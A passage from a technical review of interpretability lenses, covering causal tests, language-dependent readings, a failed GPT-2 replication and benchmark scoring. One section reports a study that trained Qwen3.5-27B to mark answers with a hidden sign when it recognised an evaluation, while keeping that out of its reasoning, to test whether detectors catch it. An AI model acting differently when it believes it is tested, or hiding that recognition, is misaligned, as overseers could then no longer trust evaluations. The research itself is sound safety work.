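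Wang and Reid ran a fuller set of tests on the same Qwen model, as a baseline for their study of looped models. Report swaps put the target in the top five 69% of the time. On two-step questions, 47 of 90 swaps produced the new answer, although Qwen answered only 57 of the questions correctly without any edit. The test with many questions about one concept gave 80 successes out of 192, close to the 76 for Claude. These results confirm that the swaps work outside Anthropic's models, but don't show whether the swaps act through the intermediate concept or through a trace of the answer.

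The injected-thought test failed completely. None of the 101 concepts that Wang and Reid injected rose above rank 173 among Qwen's possible answers.

Ablation had a specific but modest effect on Qwen. Removing the direction of the concept a question was about left 72% of Qwen's correct answers unchanged, while removing an unrelated word's direction left all of them unchanged. Removing the ten J-lens directions that best reconstructed each state left 64% unchanged, compared with 97% for ten random tokens. Claude's accuracy on two-step questions fell much further, but the questions and the exact ablation differed, so the gap may not reflect a difference between the models. Most of Qwen's answers evidently didn't depend on the removed directions.

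### Causal tests of the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues had already tested causally, in 2023, whether the directions that matter to the tuned lens also matter to the model. Their method, *causal basis extraction*, searches for the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. They remove a direction by setting the state's component along it to the average over many texts, which disturbs the model less than setting it to zero.

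They then removed each direction from the model's own hidden states. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. None of the directions strongly affected the lens but not the model. This is reassuring for a learned method, because a probe can easily rely on something the model doesn't use.

The researchers also tested whether an edit changes the lens's output and the model's output in the same way. For example, an edit that raises the probability of "dog" in the lens's output should also raise it in the model's. At each layer of Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions and replaced the state's content along them with content from a different text. The changes in the two outputs agreed better in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

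These tests concern directions that matter to the lens as a whole, which need not correspond to particular words. A lens could pass both tests even if its "spider" direction were useless for changing "spider" to "ant". Gurnee and colleagues tested the directions for individual words on Claude. On two-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction of the intermediate concept changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as ablating the corresponding direction from the logit lens or the tuned lens. Swaps along J-lens directions also produced the new answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions, in all three sizes of Claude.

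Part of the J-lens's advantage again comes from its design, since it selects directions for their effect on the output and the other two lenses don't. The swaps are a fairer comparison, because they succeed only if the model gives the answer that follows from the new concept. The tuned lens's weaker results in swaps are consistent with its tendency to skip ahead to the answer, because a direction that helps predict "8" from signs of a spider is poorly suited to replacing the concept of a spider.

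## How much of a lens reading comes from the lens?

He et al. fitted two Jacobian lenses (J-lenses) for the open model Qwen3.5-9B, one on English text and one on Chinese, and applied both to the same hidden state from a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. The English lens gave "London" as its top word, and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦, the Chinese name for London. Since the state was the same, the difference came from the lenses. Every reading depends on both the state and the lens, and researchers can easily mistake a property of one for a property of the other.

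### Do multilingual models work in English?

Researchers have used lenses to argue that multilingual models do much of their processing in English. Northeastern's *Week 1* course notes on interpretability describe an early case. Wendler and colleagues (2024) had models translate between languages, such as French "fleur" (flower) into Chinese, and applied the logit lens to the intermediate layers. The top words there were often English, although neither the input nor the output was. The obvious interpretation is that the model translates the French into English and then into Chinese.

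The course notes also give two rival explanations. The unembedding matrix was trained mostly on English text, so it may turn almost any vector into English words. Tokenization could also be responsible. For instance, if the vocabulary has one token for "flower" but splits the Chinese word into pieces, only the English word can appear whole in a reading.

A new toy model shows how the first explanation would work. Suppose the first coordinate of a state represents the concept of a dog and the second represents language, with positive values for English and negative values for French. The unembedding row for "dog" is (1, 0.5), and the row for its French translation, "chien", is (0.9, −0.5). The state (2, 0) has no language component, yet the logit lens gives "dog" a score of 2.0 and "chien" only 1.8. "Dog" ranks first only because its row has a slightly larger concept coordinate.

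According to the notes, nobody had shown causally that the model uses these English representations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides part of that evidence. Swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "long" changed Claude's answer in Chinese, so the model uses something along those directions. However, it could be using the concept of bigness, independent of any particular language. In the toy model, an edit along the "dog" direction also changes the concept coordinate, so it could change a French answer even if the state contained no English.

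### Lenses fitted on different languages

He and colleagues tested how much the language of a reading depends on the texts used to fit the lens. They fitted one lens per language by averaging the Jacobian over 100 web texts. They used these lenses to read the last position of 80 prompts at four layers in Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. For Ministral, they also fitted a second lens per language on 100 different texts, to see how much readings change when only the sample changes.

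The table gives the results from the earliest to the latest layer tested. The right-hand column uses readout features, which are directions that Sparse Readout Prism (SRP) learns and that several unembedding rows share. A score's dominant feature is the one that contributes most to it.

| Lenses compared | Different top token | Same dominant feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese | 100%, 85%, 66%, 64% | 44%, 78%, 76%, 66% |
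| Ministral, English and English | 8%, 1%, 1%, 4% | 96%, 98%, 98%, 99% |
| Ministral, Chinese and Chinese | 10%, 6%, 2%, 5% | 84%, 95%, 99%, 99% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 80%, 66%, 51%, 62% | 26%, 70%, 75%, 70% |
| Qwen, English and German | 80%, 78%, 50%, 29% | 36%, 63%, 81%, 80% |

At layer 22 of Ministral, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token for every prompt, while lenses fitted on the same language disagreed on at most 10%. A second pair of English and Chinese lenses gave almost the same result. He and colleagues call this dependence on the fitting texts *corpus conditionality*.

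The English and German lenses also disagreed, even though the researchers excluded words that look alike in the two languages, so different scripts don't fully explain the disagreement. Tripling the number of texts for the Qwen lenses hardly changed the disagreement rates. Like the J-lenses, lenses fitted by ridge regression, a relative of the tuned lens, disagreed across languages, on up to 94% of prompts when one was fitted on English text and the other on Chinese. Even when fitted on the same English texts, the Jacobian and regression lenses had different top tokens on 49–92% of prompts.

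The effect can reverse a conclusion about a model's working language. For 39 of the 80 prompts, the most common script across Qwen's layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. This disagreement was less frequent with 300 fitting texts, and it didn't occur for control prompts whose answers, such as digits, are the same in both languages.

A plausible reason is that a J-lens averages what later layers usually do with a state, and in English text they usually turn concepts into English words. Suppose that in the toy model the average Jacobian turns the state (2, 0) into (2, 0.6) for English text and (2, −0.6) for French text:

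| Lens | Score of "dog" | Score of "chien" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on English | 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 | dog |
| Fitted on French | 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7 | 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1 | chien |

The lenses give different words, but in both cases most of the top token's score comes from the concept coordinate. The real models often showed a similar pattern. For example, "London" and 伦敦 had the same dominant feature. When the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on the top token, the dominant feature was the same in 44% of cases for Qwen and 60–61% for Ministral.

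Agreement between the two lenses would mean little if it came from a feature common to nearly every token, so He and colleagues compared the full lists of feature contributions. English and Chinese readings of the same state had an average cosine similarity of about 0.70, compared with less than 0.10 for readings of different concepts from the same type of task. The shared part therefore seems to be specific to the concept. But two same-language lenses on Ministral had a similarity of 0.98–0.99, so the choice of fitting texts affects more than the language of the top word. At Ministral's layer 22, the dominant feature differed in more than half of the prompts.

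These results show that English words in a fitted lens's reading don't justify concluding that the model computes in English, as Gurnee and colleagues did when their lens showed English words for a Chinese prompt. The results don't rule out computation in English, since the Chinese lens could equally be imposing Chinese on a state that leans towards English. They also can't explain Wendler and colleagues' finding, because the logit lens isn't fitted to any texts. The main rival explanation for that finding is still the bias of the unembedding matrix. Repeating the "big" and "long" swap with directions from a Chinese lens would be informative. If those directions worked equally well, the successful swap with English directions would be no reason to think the model works in English.

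### The failed replication on GPT-2

He et al. changed the lens and kept the model fixed. An independent researcher's attempt to replicate the J-lens's advantage on GPT-2 shows that which lens looks better can also depend on the model and the measure. The researcher, a self-described beginner, fitted the J-lens on 30 sequences of text, and later on 150, compared with 1,000 in the original study. The code passed two checks. With an identity matrix in place of the Jacobian, it gave exactly the logit lens's output, and its derivatives matched the measured effects of small changes to within about one part in a million.

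The first measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's top next token, over 60 new prompts. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens ranked that token lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers. Its median rank for the token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's median stayed between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens ranked the token higher in only one of 23 layers, by one place, at around 220th.

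The second measure was the log-probability of tokens up to five positions ahead. On GPT-2 small, the logit lens scored 8 to 9 nats higher, so it gave those tokens thousands of times as much probability. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest token to about 7.3 for the furthest.

Next-token accuracy is an unfair test of a lens meant to show unspoken concepts. If a model is computing how many legs a spider has, a good reading at some layer would rank "spider" above "8", which this measure would count as an error. The GPT-2 result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting Claude's next token in most layers.

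The test on later tokens is fairer, because the J-lens averages a state's effects on all later positions, and Yan and colleagues interpret its readings as forecasts. A large loss on this test counts against the lens. Still, many of the next five tokens in ordinary text are words like "the" and "of", which carry little information about the concepts the model is using.

Neither measure includes a prompt with a known unspoken step. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial, uses such prompts. On an open model with 0.8 billion parameters, the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six of Gurnee and colleagues' test sets. That model is only about twice the size of GPT-2 medium, so small size alone probably doesn't explain the failed replication. But the two studies differ in both model and measure, so comparing them can't show which matters more. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves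 the J-lens less to correct.

The average was evidently part of the problem. When the researcher left out the first 16 positions of each sequence, the J-lens's typical rank in early layers improved from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. The J++ lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey is meant to fix a similar problem. But even the best setting on GPT-2 was far behind the logit lens.

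The replication is good evidence that the J-lens predicts GPT-2's text poorly. It is still unclear whether the J-lens can show unspoken concepts in GPT-2. This is hard to test because a model this small may not take many unspoken steps reliably.

### Common words and model families

GPT-2's final normalization rescales the hidden state and then adds a learned vector β. Each token's score under either lens therefore includes the inner product of its unembedding row with β, which is the same for every text. The researcher found that these constants correlate with the logarithm of token frequency at 0.656, so this term tends to raise the scores of common words relative to rare ones, whatever the hidden state is.

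Subtracting the constants dropped the right token at the first layer from rank 43 to 910 under the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 under the J-lens, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The logit lens still predicted better than the J-lens in every layer, but much of the apparent success at the first layer came from the constants.

Another variant shows that ranks can be misleading. When the researcher kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix, the J-lens beat the logit lens in 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. A lens that ignores the text can score well because common tokens are often the right answer, so every lens should have to beat a fixed list of tokens sorted by frequency.

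Comparing two similar prompts removes much of this bias, because anything the lens adds to both readings cancels out. *U-Space* used pairs of prompts in which only one prompt caused a certain kind of uncertainty and neither named it. It then applied the J-lens to the difference between the hidden states. The top words included "ambiguous" for ambiguity, and "controversial" and "contentious" for conflicting evidence. A constant preference for certain words can't explain why the words matched the kind of uncertainty.

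The best lens also depends on the model. Wang and Reid asked three models to think of a sport without saying its name. In one model, the J-lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54 at a middle layer, while the logit lens showed punctuation fragments at about 0.001. In Huginn-0125, which applies the same layers repeatedly, the logit lens already showed the right word everywhere, though weakly. The difference is probably that Huginn's intermediate states are already closer to the coordinates of its output. Someone using only the logit lens might instead conclude that Huginn represents the sport and the other model does not.

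### Tests with known answers

To measure a lens's errors, researchers need hidden states whose content they know. They can plant the content, as in the models that keep a secret word, or write prompts that should require a particular unspoken step. Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts of the second kind, which other researchers now use as a standard test.

*How to track your tangent space* (2026) scores these prompts by finding the best rank that any accepted word reaches in any layer of a chosen range, then taking the median over prompts. Chance adds little to this score, even though it uses the best of many layers. With 100,000 tokens and 20 layers, a random ranking would put a given word in the top ten in at least one layer only about 0.2% of the time.

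A bigger weakness is that the score ignores false positives. A lens that shows "spider" for the spider question gets full credit even if it also shows "spider" for questions about cars. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by an outside researcher, predicts that the J-lens will produce many false positives and miss important things, and treats it mainly as a source of hypotheses. Running the same search on prompts that don't involve the concept would measure the false positives.

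The prompts also rest on the assumption that the model represents the intermediate concept. If the model answers the spider question from a memorized association, without representing a spider, a lens that doesn't show "spider" is right but gets a bad score.

WorkspaceBench is a newer benchmark for lenses meant to show a model's workspace. mischief recommends using the benchmark's list of what such a lens should be able to do as a guide to which tasks matter.

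A harder test uses a model trained to hide something that varies from prompt to prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) studies whether interpretability methods can detect that a model has recognized a test without saying so. Normally nobody can check this, because asking the model changes the prompt.

They therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to signal with a code when it recognized an evaluation. First, they fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Then they trained it to stop mentioning evaluations or the sign in its reasoning. The system prompt told the model that it belonged to this family. The sign in the final answer is the label a detector has to predict.

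The sign depended strongly on whether the model was told it was being evaluated. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU exam questions, but in only 0.1% when the system prompt said that this was not an evaluation. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, its rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the prompt said that this was an evaluation. Without such hints, the sign appeared mostly on exam-like questions and seldom on requests that test the model's safety. The label therefore covers only part of what people mean by evaluation awareness.

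Donnelly and colleagues then compared ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring J-lens readings, and activation oracles. They built every method on the original Qwen, so none could have learned what the sign meant. The J-lens scores summed the lens's probabilities for words about evaluation, and some versions subtracted the sum for words about deployment or for unrelated words.

The table gives the AUROC just before the model began its reasoning, the best position overall. A value of 0.5 is chance.

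| Test prompts | Best probe | J-lens, Anthropic's scoring | J-lens, best scoring | Best oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user chats) | 0.794 | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The best J-lens score had the highest median, 0.717, but the researchers conclude that no method is reliable. That figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of 22 scoring methods, picked after seeing the results. Anthropic's scoring method was close to chance with the same lens and hidden states. The choice of words and how to add them up therefore mattered more than the choice between a probe and a J-lens.

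Simple baselines also did surprisingly well. Every BBH prompt began with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, better than any method in the table. For the oracles, the baseline was the same model without its special training. With the best of the same 18 ways to ask the question, it reached a median of 0.580, so the training added only about 0.05.

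Timing may explain part of the failure. The methods were used to predict a sign that appears only in the final answer, and the model may not recognize a test until partway through its reasoning. A state from before that point would contain no recognition to detect. But readings from later in the reasoning were mostly no better, so timing explains at most part of the failure.

One of the probes was also much better for steering than for reading. Its direction was the difference between the average states for prompts that described an evaluation and prompts that described deployment. Adding this direction to the model's states raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it on WildChat lowered the rate from 14.8% to 0.9%. But projecting the states onto it predicted the sign no better than chance on three of the four sets of prompts.

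### What a missing word can show

A concept can be missing from a reading because it has no single-token name. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* gives the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to infer "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon". At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but "black" could also be the start of "black coffee". Because of the same limitation, *U-Space* had to drop every term longer than one token when choosing words for different kinds of uncertainty.

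The concept may also appear under another name. Searching the Chinese lens's reading for "London" would miss 伦敦, so a search should include synonyms and translations. A list of words also leaves out who did what to whom, even if the model represents it. According to *A Bag of Concepts?*, J-lens readings barely differ between variations of the same sentence.

Even a word that appears is only a label for part of the state. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an active J-space pattern as a word on the model's mind. Results from He and colleagues suggest a more cautious wording, that the state contains something the lens associates with that word, given the texts it was fitted on.

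A concept's absence from a lens reading may be weaker evidence than its presence. The better version of Concept Lens, which ranks whole phrases, found the right concept in its top ten for 54.5% of prompts. Suppose it also showed the concept in 5% of cases where the model didn't represent it, a figure that nobody has measured. If a researcher starts out thinking the concept is 50% likely to be present, finding it in the reading raises that probability to 92%, while not finding it lowers the probability only to 32%. With the weaker version, which found 36.6% of concepts, not finding it lowers the probability to 40%.

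A word's absence from a lens reading is stronger evidence when the lens has reliably shown that word in similar prompts where the model needed the concept. Audits for evaluation awareness don't yet have that track record. Anthropic's scoring method was near chance on Donnelly and colleagues' model, so a low score for words about testing would be almost no evidence that the model believed it was talking to a real user.
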